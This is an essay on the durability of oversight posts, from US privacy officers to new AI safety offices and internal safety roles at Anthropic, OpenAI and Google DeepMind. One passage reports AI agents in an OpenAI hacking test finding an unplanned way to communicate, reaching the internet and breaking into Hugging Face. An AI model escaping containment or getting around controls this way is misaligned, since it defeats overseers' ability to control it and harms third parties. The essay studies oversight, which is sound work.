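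The two accounts differ on how many officials lost their posts and whether the department dismissed or reassigned them. Both rely largely on the same March 2026 *WIRED* report. A wider purge may also explain some of the removals. The Washington Examiner's *At least 15 senior CBP employees were pushed out under Noem* describes departures from the border agency under Kristi Noem, then the department's secretary, but it is unclear whether any privacy officials were among them. The department said the forms were privileged internal documents. According to the Electronic Privacy Information Center's notice *WIRED* (2026), the group's senior counsel replied that the law calls for agencies to black out sensitive passages instead of withholding whole records.

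### Which practices became precedents

Swire's post as privacy counselor at OMB fails the third of the four checks because the next administration dropped it, so it did not set a precedent. But his website notices lasted once Congress had made them compulsory.

Peggy Irving has a stronger claim to having set a lasting precedent. No law required the IRS to write privacy impact assessments, most agencies did not write them, and her practice spread before Congress made it law. However, she borrowed the idea from Canada, and the 2002 Act took effect before it was clear whether agencies would have kept the practice voluntarily. Their uneven compliance afterwards suggests that many would not have.

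O'Connor Kelly's practice of reporting directly to Congress passes the first two checks. The clause was ambiguous, and other departments' privacy officials had to send their reports to their own inspector general. The third check is harder to judge, because Congress wrote her interpretation into law two years after she left, so her successors were no longer free to choose. The president and then the Justice Department disputed that the officer could report to Congress without review.

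Her practice of placing privacy officers in the operating divisions lasted better. State had nothing comparable. Cooney kept the arrangement, and in June 2009, under a president of the other party, the deputy secretary ordered the department's main agencies to appoint senior privacy officers. O'Connor Kelly's recruits were influential for years. One of them, Rebecca Richards, stayed at the department for nearly a decade and in 2014 became the first civil liberties and privacy officer of the National Security Agency. The advisory committee O'Connor Kelly founded continued long after she left, until the department ended the memberships of all its advisory committees in January 2025.

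Ridge's support and the department's newness explain a good deal of this. It also mattered that Ridge chose someone who had already helped DoubleClick repair its reputation on privacy. But Ridge was no longer in office when others codified and extended what she had started, in 2007 and 2009.

The privacy officers in the department's agencies failed the fourth check in 2025 and 2026, when the department gave them more authority and then removed some who objected to its orders. The 2007 law requires the secretary to explain the removal of the chief privacy officer to Congress, but not the removal of agency privacy officers.

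## New AI oversight posts in governments, from 2023

Most AI oversight posts that governments have created since 2023 are no more secure than those of the privacy officers in Homeland Security's agencies. None of the founding laws or orders gave the holder a fixed term, and a president, minister or department head can usually replace the holder at any time. *Trump v. Slaughter* ended removal protection at most independent US agencies, but it changed little for the American AI posts because they had no such protection.

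### Chief AI officers in US agencies

A chief AI officer is the official responsible for a federal agency's use and governance of AI. The Department of Health and Human Services appointed one in 2021. President Biden extended the post across the government by executive order in October 2023. OMB, the White House budget office, described the job in memorandum M-24-10 in March 2024, and agencies then had 60 days to name someone.

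The memorandum told the officer both to promote AI within the agency and to manage its risks. Before using a system that could affect people's safety or rights, such as one that helped decide who received a benefit, an agency had to assess its likely impact and test it in realistic conditions. The agency then had to keep monitoring the results. The same officer who promoted AI could waive a safeguard in writing if following it would increase risk overall or seriously obstruct important work.

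OMB set a minimum seniority for the officer but not a staff size. It also let agencies give the role to an existing official with enough knowledge of AI, and most large departments did. Officeholders change too often for an exact count to stay accurate. Among the early officers, Eric Hysen was also chief information officer at Homeland Security, Charles Worthington was chief technology officer at Veterans Affairs, and Vinay Singh was chief financial officer at Housing and Urban Development.

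Agencies had good reasons to appoint chief AI officers who already held another post. Few senior officials understood AI, and a chief information officer who controls the computing budget can stop a project without persuading anyone. But that officer may also have chosen the system being overseen. OMB did not prohibit this for chief AI officers, although European law would treat it as a conflict of interest in a data protection officer.

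President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, and in April 2025 OMB replaced the memorandum with M-25-21. The new version kept the officers and their power to issue waivers, but shortened the list of safeguards for "high-impact" systems. It put more emphasis on promoting AI, and the White House described the officers as "change agents and AI advocates". The post survived the change of party in the White House, and Worthington stayed in both his jobs.

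The officers' most visible product is an annual public inventory of how each agency uses AI. They had little to do with creating it, because Trump ordered the first inventories in 2020 and Congress made them a legal requirement in 2022. Precedents that the first officers set themselves are harder to identify. The most likely ones are their decisions on waivers, where OMB left much of the judgement to them.

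State governments have appointed similar officials with even less support. A November 2026 survey by the association of state chief information officers, summarised in StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026), found that at least 46 states had put someone in charge of AI. However, 56 per cent of respondents had no dedicated AI budget, and 75 per cent called short staffing a major challenge.

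### The US institute and its directors

The US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration announced in November 2023, tested advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. It belonged to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that develops measurement standards. It had no power to regulate and no statute of its own. Elizabeth Kelly, a White House economic adviser, became its first director in February 2024. *US AI Safety Institute*, an online reference page, puts its initial budget at $10 million.

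Kelly had no legal right to see companies' models, so she negotiated for access. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements that let the institute test major new models before and after release. Its staff and their British counterparts then tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. The two governments published the results in November, about four weeks after Anthropic had released the model, which was too late for readers to influence the release.

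Kelly left in February 2025, soon after the change of president. In June, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST (2025) told its staff that CAISI would be industry's "primary point of contact" in the government. The center continued testing under voluntary agreements and, for a time, continued to publish. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, rating them below American models on performance and security.

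The Commerce Department next chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, in April 2026, but replaced him before he had finished the hiring process, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*. The department said only that it had decided to go in another direction. Сизов (2026), in *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку*, a Ukrainian summary of American coverage, cites a *Washington Post* report that officials pushed Burns out because he had worked at Anthropic, with which the administration was in dispute.

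His replacement, Chris Fall, had been an Energy Department official in Trump's first term. He then spent nearly four years at MITRE, a nonprofit that does technical research for the government, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Fall resigned in July after three months. Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST only weeks earlier, took over as acting director while remaining NIST director, according to ANSI's *Movers and Shakers* (2026).

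By November, CAISI's staff were reporting to the White House, and it still had no permanent leader, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). During the vacancies of 2026, it had also stopped publishing its research. Kelly's practice of publishing had lasted through the changes of president and name, but it had never become a rule, so CAISI could end it without breaking one.

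In June the Commerce Department took the government's strongest action against an AI company that year, using an export control order that effectively forced Anthropic to withdraw two of its models, Mythos and Fable. It lifted the restriction by the end of the month, after Lutnick said he was satisfied with the company's safety plans. Сизов notes that CAISI was not at the centre of the dispute, and that the White House did not name it among the agencies in a cybersecurity programme launched in July.

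### Ian Hogarth and the British institute

The British institute began at almost the same time and with the same legal weakness. It grew out of a taskforce on advanced AI, for which the government set aside £100 million in 2023. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had just published an essay urging companies to slow down, became chair that June. He agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that built advanced AI. In November the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute.

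No law specified how Hogarth should run it. He chose to recruit researchers from leading AI companies and universities, at salaries well above normal civil service pay, and reported on the hiring in public progress updates. Like Kelly, he needed companies' consent to access their models. Several companies had promised at an international summit in November 2023 to let governments test their models, but in early 2024 the press reported that most had not yet given the institute pre-release access.

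In May 2024 the institute published its first test results without naming the models. Withholding the names probably made companies more willing to cooperate, but customers could not use the results to choose between products. The institute also released its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use, so other researchers could use its methods even without access to the same models.

Labour replaced the Conservatives in government in July 2024 and kept the institute and its chair. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and dropped bias and freedom of speech from its work, to concentrate on serious risks such as weapons and cyberattacks. The institute continued testing, publishing and hiring technical staff. By the end of 2025 its staff had tested more than 30 advanced models.

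Hogarth's choices have therefore lasted better than Kelly's, but he had far more money and political support. His initial budget was about twelve times hers, and the prime minister who created the taskforce had made AI safety a personal cause. The incoming Labour ministers shared that interest, while the incoming Trump administration distrusted the word "safety". Hogarth stayed through the change of government, so it is not yet clear what a successor would keep. Kelly's successors kept her voluntary agreements for a while, since the agreements cost the government little and suited companies that wanted official testing.

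### The EU AI Office

The European Commission created its AI Office in early 2024 to supervise the most capable AI models under the EU's new AI Act. The office is part of the Commission's digital policy department, not a separate agency. Lucilla Sioli, who had directed AI policy in the same department, became its first head that June. Some of its units write rules and study safety, while others promote AI by supporting European research and encouraging companies to adopt the technology.

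The EU AI Act required a code of practice to show companies how to comply, and let the AI Office decide much of how it was drafted. The office asked independent experts, mostly academics, to chair the working groups, invited about a thousand participants and published successive drafts. The final code appeared in July 2025, more than two months late. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

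Legal duties for companies began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. It told signatories that in the meantime it would work with them instead of treating every gap as a breach. On 2 August 2026 it gained the power to demand documents, test models, restrict them in the European market and fine their makers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine companies that refuse access.

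The office sits inside the Commission, so it would not meet the independence test that EU judges set for data protection authorities. The Commission wants European AI companies to grow and also decides whether to fine them. The office has outlasted one change of political leadership so far, when new commissioners took over in December 2024, and Sioli remained its head.

### New York's financial regulator takes on AI

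New York's office is the newest, and many of its practices are not yet settled. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would revise it. In March 2026, MLex's *New York expands requirements of state's AI transparency law* (2026) reported that she had signed the amended version, which created an office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The law's main duties begin on 1 January 2027.

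The amended text, published by the New York State Senate, covers developers of models that take more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. It places the heaviest duties on "large" developers, those whose annual revenue, including affiliates, exceeds $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. They must also file a disclosure statement with the office, renew it every two years and pay a share of the cost of supervision.

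Only one sentence of the Act describes the office itself. The office is part of the department, reports to the superintendent of financial services and carries out the law. The Act does not specify who should lead the office, how long that person should serve or on what grounds the superintendent may dismiss them.

In September 2026 Hochul named the first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, as deputy director for carrying out the Act, according to *New York plans November registration push for large AI developers* (2026). She did not name a director, and the superintendent, Kaitlin Asrow, was serving in an acting capacity. Gilman is a lawyer who had been head of compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company, and taught at Fordham University's law school. Department staff with knowledge of technology and cybersecurity were already working on the law, and Asrow expected more hires.

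The office, called DIGIT (Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust), has therefore begun with a lawyer and a borrowed staff, much as Hesse's first data protection commissioner did. It is also part of a financial regulator. The law firm Alston & Bird notes that the department now has direct authority over AI developers that have nothing to do with finance. The department's supervisors are used to examining banks in confidence, charging them for the cost and receiving reports of cyberattacks within 72 hours, and the RAISE Act has close equivalents of all three. If the office comes to resemble a bank regulator, Gilman may be less responsible than the legislators who placed it in the department.

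The Act requires companies to publish their safety frameworks but does not require the office to assess their quality. Asrow said the office was building a process to examine them, an early choice that goes beyond the Act. Later officeholders could keep or drop this process. It would matter because the law lets each company write the standards by which the state then judges it.

The office opened its registration portal on 10 November, and large developers have until 1 January to register, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The office must publish a list of those that register. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day plus the unpaid share of costs. A full year of daily fines comes to $365,000, less than 0.1 per cent of the revenue of the smallest company covered.

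### Confidential reports and what the office may publish

Every developer the Act covers must report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours of learning enough to believe that one has happened. If life is in imminent danger, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Normally every three months, large developers must also send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from models they use internally. They may propose a different schedule, which the office can accept or reject.

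Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, explains that internal use matters because AI companies often run more advanced models internally than they release, sometimes with fewer safeguards. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of AI agents, most of them copies of an unreleased model, and had turned off some safeguards for the tests. The agents found an unplanned way to communicate, gained access to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

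OpenAI may not have had to report such an event under New York's law. A loss of control or the theft of a model's internal data counts only if it causes death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. It is debatable whether agents that exploit an overlooked gap have deceived anyone.

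The developer makes the first judgement, but the office can write rules and ask for more information. Its answers to the first few borderline cases will probably guide what companies report afterwards. The first officeholder can have real influence here because legislators left the question open and companies will adjust their procedures to the answer.

The public will see little of this directly, because incident reports and risk summaries are exempt from New York's public-records law. From 2028 the office must produce an annual report that gives anonymised totals of the incidents it has reviewed and suggests any changes to the Act. So few companies are large enough to fall under the main duties that readers might guess which one was responsible for an incident. Gilman and his colleagues could respond by publishing less, but the Act also lets them include anything they consider relevant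 to the safety of these models, provided they protect trade secrets and security.

New York's office sends its annual report to the governor and to leaders of both parties in the legislature. The office also reports to the superintendent, whom the governor appoints, and the Act does not specify whether the superintendent may edit the report before it is sent. Nuala O'Connor Kelly faced almost the same ambiguity at Homeland Security in 2003 and treated it as permission to write to Congress directly. Whoever signs New York's first report will have to decide whether to do the same.

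Narayan proposes that states share the confidential reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. The Act allows this without an amendment, since the office may pass reports to other government bodies as it sees fit. California would be a natural partner. Its own law on advanced AI took effect a year earlier and requires incident reports to go to the state's emergency services office, which has no special expertise in AI.

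### The attorney general's enforcement unit

New York's office can fine companies over registration and payment, but only the attorney general can sue over safety failures. In November 2026 Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit for AI safety, standards, enforcement and transparency, known as ASSET. Cristy Phillips, previously a special counsel in James's economic justice division, will lead it. StateScoop reported that the unit will also enforce laws on chatbots and children, support other investigations and propose new policies.

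Large developers that fail to report, mislead the public about catastrophic risks or break their own frameworks face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Smaller developers must also report incidents within 72 hours, but the penalty section does not cover them.

One advantage of separating the two offices is that the governor cannot dismiss James, whom New Yorkers elect, or tell her unit to drop a case. The risk is that each office will have only some of the relevant information. Companies send confidential reports to DIGIT. Technology workers can take their concerns to a whistleblower portal run by James's office, according to *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026). DIGIT must consider passing reports to the attorney general but does not have to do so. The Estes fraud went on for years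 partly because agencies did not compare what they knew.

Both offices could lose their purpose if the federal government overrides state law. In December 2025 Trump created a task force to challenge state AI rules in court, and a White House official told Spangler that "a patchwork of conflicting state laws" would undermine American innovation. A draft bill in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI, the weakened federal office. It would also restrict state laws, which would limit New York's office. A coalition of state lawmakers opposes the bill because of those restrictions.

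### What has lasted so far

Few of these offices have had a real succession, so the record is short. The table leaves out practices that the law required from the beginning.

| Practice | What it has outlasted | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Giving the chief AI officer's job to someone with another post | A change of president in 2025 | OMB still allows it |
| US testing of models by voluntary agreement | A change of president and of name in 2025 | Continued after the change, under a centre that now lacks a permanent head |
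| US publication of test results | The same changes | Stopped by November 2026 |
| British publication and technical hiring | A change of government in 2024 and of name in 2025 | Continued under the same chair |
| Outside experts drafting the EU's code of practice | No comparable change since the code appeared | The Commission now enforces the duties that the code explains |
| New York's examination of safety frameworks | Nothing yet | The office is still designing the process |

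The American practices that lasted caused little trouble for people in power. Giving an existing official a second role saves departments money, and voluntary testing needs a company's consent. Publishing, which can embarrass companies and officials, stopped. Similarly, Congress accepted Alice Rivlin's rule that the Congressional Budget Office make no recommendations, but discouraged her television appearances.

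### How the older offices compare

The Atomic Energy Commission had to both promote and regulate nuclear power, and chief AI officers have a smaller version of that double role. However, the commission promoted an industry, while a chief AI officer promotes their own agency's use of a technology and judges the results. Their position is closer to that of government departments before 1978, where managers often controlled the staff who investigated their programmes. New York's office has "innovation" in its name, but the RAISE Act gives it no duty to help the industry grow, so New York avoids the double role more clearly than the EU does. Separating the roles may not be enough, since the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was still too close to the industry four years after Congress separated it from promotion.

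Evidence on officers who hold two posts is mixed. At the State Department, an official with many other duties oversaw much thinner privacy studies than Homeland Security's dedicated officer did. Raman is in a similar position, since he also has a whole standards agency to run. Hyman Rickover held two posts as well, but they made him stricter because both gave him authority over the same reactors. An officer who also controls the computing budget has some of that advantage, but it helps only if the officer is willing to refuse a system that the agency's leaders want, and none of these officers has Rickover's allies in Congress.

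Unlike inspectors general, CAISI has no right to report to Congress unedited. Its superiors can block publication by not approving it, and Congress may never learn what the staff found. Chief AI officers must tell OMB about their waivers, but OMB is part of the White House. Inspectors general can still audit both CAISI and the chief AI officers, although many of their offices have shrunk since 2025.

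### Where the comparison breaks down

Edward Teller's committee had six years to develop its methods, while engineers built only a modest number of reactors. An AI office may see several new generations of models before it finishes hiring. New York's first public totals will not appear until 2028, when the models behind the incidents of early 2027 may already be out of use. Slow offices may therefore depend more on general habits, such as publishing promptly, than on any particular test. A first officeholder's technical choices could also become irrelevant long before a successor could abandon them.

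AI oversight also differs from nuclear oversight in the access officials have. The Atomic Energy Commission could withhold a reactor's fuel, whereas AI companies own their models, and the American and British institutes test them by invitation. Testers who depend on an invitation have a reason to avoid offending the company. On paper, the EU's new powers remove much of that dependence, but New York's Act does not expressly give its office a right to test models. The withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026 shows that governments do have means of compulsion, but the commerce secretary, rather than an institute, used them, and did so without a published standard that a later official could follow.

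Nuclear regulators were also short of experts, but many early nuclear experts had trained on government projects, whereas most of today's leading AI specialists trained at the companies the new offices oversee. Hiring from those companies brings in people who understand the models but raises doubts about their loyalties. Hogarth sold his holdings and stayed, while Burns, who had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, was in office for less than a week.

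New York is setting up a research centre at Binghamton University whose researchers could advise DIGIT without having worked for a company that registers with it. SUNY, the state university system, describes it as the only public academic centre for basic technical research into AI safety, security and transparency. Gilman's next few hires will show whether the office wants people who can test a model or mainly people who can read a compliance report.

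## New AI oversight posts inside AI companies, from 2023

New York's office will examine safety frameworks that AI companies write for themselves. Some of these frameworks assign people inside the companies to enforce them. No law required Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind to create such posts, so each company decided how much power the holders would have, as American firms had done with their first chief privacy officers.

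Some earlier bodies closed before their first members or leaders had successors. In 2019 Google announced an outside council on AI ethics and cancelled it about a week later, after employees objected to one of its members. In July 2023 OpenAI formed a "Superalignment" team to study how to control AI far more capable than people. It dissolved the team in May 2024, when both of the team's leaders resigned.

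### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy listed dangerous abilities a model might acquire, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and the safeguards the company would then need. It also created the post of Responsible Scaling Officer to make sure the company complied. Sam McCandlish held the post first, and Jared Kaplan succeeded him in October 2024. Both are co-founders of Anthropic, and both held the post alongside another senior job. At the handover, McCandlish was chief technology officer and Kaplan was chief science officer.

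The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force in 2025 committed the company to keeping the post. The officer and the chief executive decided together whether a model's safeguards were good enough, so in principle the officer could delay a release. The officer also interpreted unclear passages in the policy and received staff reports of breaches, but had no fixed term or protection from removal.

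A data protection officer in the EU could not also have held Kaplan's other job, because he would have been checking research that he helped to direct. But Anthropic's founders are much harder to push aside than a hired compliance officer. Fortune reported in October 2026, the month the company filed to go public, that one share, held through a company of the seven co-founders, carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on almost everything except the election of most directors. McCandlish and Kaplan are two of the seven, so their independence from the chief executive came from being founders, and a successor hired from outside would lack it.

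Anthropic keeps a public log of changes to the policy, and the entry for the month Kaplan took over lists several lapses (Anthropic, 2026). The company had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk. It also lengthened the interval between tests to six months so that staff would not rush them. The company thus set an example of admitting breaches, but also of relaxing a rule it had just broken.

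### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is the closest thing Anthropic has to an outside overseer. Its trustees may not own the company's shares directly. They choose their own successors and, according to the October filing, elect a majority of the board. They can therefore influence a release only through the directors they elect.

The first five trustees took office in 2023, and two of them soon left. Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, stepped down within months. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, left in 2024 for the US AI Safety Institute. The Trust elected its first director, the software executive Jay Kreps, in May 2024.

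In April 2026 Anthropic gave the trustees the right to receive regular briefings, request an outside review of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers. The next risk report appeared in August, and Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trustees had not requested a review. Anthropic had still arranged outside reviews of parts of the report. A power that its first holders don't use can look like a formality by the time a successor wants to use it. The Trust's authority has no end date, although the filing allows it to be amended.

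### OpenAI's preparedness team and board committee

OpenAI announced a preparedness team in October 2023 under Aleksander Madry, a computer scientist on leave from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The team tests models for dangerous abilities. In December OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework, which resembles Anthropic's policy. Under the framework, an internal safety group advises on each release and the company's leadership decides, though the board can reverse the decision. The head of preparedness can therefore influence releases but not veto them, and management can reassign the head at any time.

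Four people led the team within 28 months. In July 2024 OpenAI moved Madry to a research project, and Joaquin Quiñonero Candela and Lilian Weng took over. Weng left the company that November, and Quiñonero Candela had moved to other work by the following spring. OpenAI advertised for a new head in December 2025, at a salary of $555,000, and hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic in February 2026.

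The month OpenAI moved Madry, the *Washington Post* reported that the company had squeezed the team's tests of its GPT-4o model into about a week to meet a launch date. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but conceded that the launch had been stressful for staff. It described Madry's move as a new research assignment, and no public evidence connects the move to the shortened testing.

OpenAI's board created its Safety and Security Committee on 28 May 2024. Eleven days earlier, Jan Leike, the former head of its Superalignment team, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sam Altman, the chief executive, sat on the committee at first and so would have reviewed his own decisions. He left in September, when the committee became independent under Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. The committee can delay a release until the company has dealt with its concerns.

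In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a public purpose as well as profit. The attorneys general of Delaware and California made the committee one of their conditions for allowing the change. The committee belongs to the nonprofit that controls the company. Its chair may observe the commercial board's meetings but may not sit on that board. The committee can halt even a release that the framework would permit. Soon after the change, Kolter told the Associated Press that he could not say whether the committee had ever halted a release, because its proceedings were confidential.

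### Google DeepMind's councils

Google DeepMind has no single officer of this kind. Its Frontier Safety Framework, first published in May 2024, relies on committees of senior staff. Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, a vice president, have chaired a Responsibility and Safety Council. Shane Legg, a co-founder and chief scientist for artificial general intelligence, has led a separate council on the risks of very capable systems. Since February 2025 the framework has called for a review of the safety case before Google releases a model that has reached one of the framework's listed danger levels. The September 2025 version extended this approach to large-scale internal use of such models.

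Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro widely available in March 2025 and published its first safety document on the model about three weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking promises it had made at a summit in Seoul the year before. Google, which had described the first release as experimental, replied that it was keeping its commitments and had tested the model rigorously. Outsiders could not tell which council, if any, had approved the timing.

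| Post or body | Holders | Who chooses them | Can they delay a release? | Other jobs | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | McCandlish from 2023, Kaplan from October 2024 | The company | Jointly with the chief executive | Yes, senior research or technical posts | Risk reports and a log of policy changes |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Five trustees at first, with replacements since | The trustees | Only through the directors they elect | Yes | The trustees' appointments |
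| OpenAI's head of preparedness | Madry, then Quiñonero Candela and Weng, then Scandinaro | The company | No, they advise | Usually not | Test results for new models |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Kolter as chair since September 2024 | The nonprofit's board | Yes | Yes, Kolter is a professor | Very little, since its proceedings are confidential |
| Google DeepMind's councils | Ibrahim and King, and Legg | The company | They review safety cases | Yes, executive posts | Safety documents for new models |

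### Rewriting the commitments

Anthropic originally promised to pause development and release if a model was about to become too dangerous for its safeguards, as GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The company revised its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) several times before it dropped this promise. On 14 May 2025, it narrowed the security standard for its more dangerous models so that it no longer required protection against model theft by sophisticated insiders, such as skilled employees. Anthropic called the revision minor. Eight days later it applied the standard for the first time, to Claude Opus 4.

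The larger change came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separated what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world might be less safe. Its stricter commitments therefore apply only when it is confident that its main competitors are doing the same. In exchange, it promised to publish regular risk reports and a public plan with goals, and to grade itself on them.

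The argument is reasonable, but any competing company can make it, and the others had already done so. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones. Google DeepMind had warned that its adoption of protective measures might depend on whether others adopted them. The three companies had different officers and committees but reached similar positions, which suggests that competition shaped these policies more than any officeholder did.

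### Deciding that a threshold has been crossed

Anthropic applied its stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, because it could no longer rule out that the model would help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Two months later OpenAI did the same for biological risks with its ChatGPT agent. Neither company had firm proof that its model had crossed the threshold for those safeguards. The safeguards have a drawback, because their filters block some harmless requests as well as dangerous ones.

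The threshold for automated research has been harder to apply. It concerns AI that speeds up the development of AI, which could make every other danger arrive sooner. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the version of the threshold then in force. It admitted that ruling this out was becoming difficult and required more subjective judgement than it would like, and it rewrote the policy two weeks later.

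Under the July 2026 version, Anthropic has crossed the threshold if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic has also crossed it if AI progress is twice as fast as it would be without significant help from AI, and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. Progress compounds, so doubling the rate squares the yearly gain. In the policy's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing and three times the efficiency, or 3 × 3 = 9 times the effective effort. At double the rate, one year brings two normal years of progress, or 9 × 9 = 81 times the effective effort.

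In its August risk report, which covered models up to 15 July, Anthropic told the public that AI was making research faster "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests advanced AI models, calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

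METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The same day, 5 November, METR published its own measurement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which put Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks at around twice its rate between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. METR's estimate from a broad index of test scores was 1.9, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When it included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. It guessed that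 AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration.

These numbers do not settle whether Anthropic had crossed a threshold of exactly two. METR's comparison period also differs from the policy's baseline, which excludes significant help from AI. If AI was already speeding up research a little in 2025, the acceleration against the policy's baseline would be larger than METR's figure. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, concluded from the assessment and the policy that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold.

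On 10 November Anthropic declared in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, and said it was not relying on observations of current models. The policy allows either ground, and relying on expectations let Anthropic accept the conclusion without conceding that its August report had been wrong. But acting on a forecast is more cautious than waiting for proof. A later officer who wanted to wait for a measured doubling would now have to explain why the company had not waited in 2026.

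The declaration did not require Anthropic to stop anything. The policy's measures for this threshold include ambitious security research, detailed logs of all critical AI development, and risk reports reviewed by at least one disinterested outside expert.

### What METR could publish

The terms of outside scrutiny changed within months in METR's 2026 reviews of Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) published a review of the company's February risk report and found that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the models. METR objected to the survey's sample size and wording, and pointed out that people are poor judges of how much the models speed up their own work.

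*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examines the August report's section on misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues aims its developers did not intend. The reviewers saw only the internal version of the report. They disclosed that Anthropic could veto publication of the review or remove any part of it. Anthropic removed nothing, and its comments led only to minor changes.

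The November assessment was much more thorough. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from 12 August. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on training, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, although Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

This time Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it was protecting confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Nuala O'Connor Kelly stopped her department from editing most of her reports, whereas METR accepted editing and made sure readers would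 know about it. Future evaluators could ask for the same right, which would be a small concession for a company.

The redactions still affected public debate. Mainly test scores survived, and news coverage compressed that evidence further. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. That leaves out the estimate's wide range and its restriction to well-specified tasks. Readers cannot judge METR's confidence because the stronger part of its case is redacted.

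### The proposal for evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on AI companies to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed as a first step that every leading company give outside evaluators the kind of ongoing access an employee has. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trained its models as well as the finished products. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom bank regulators place inside large banks, and committed Anthropic to the step at once.

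In October Anthropic began giving this access to a METR team. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the company gave six people equipment and desks but could still require some redactions. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests mattered too, along with access. Hugging Face was in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator.

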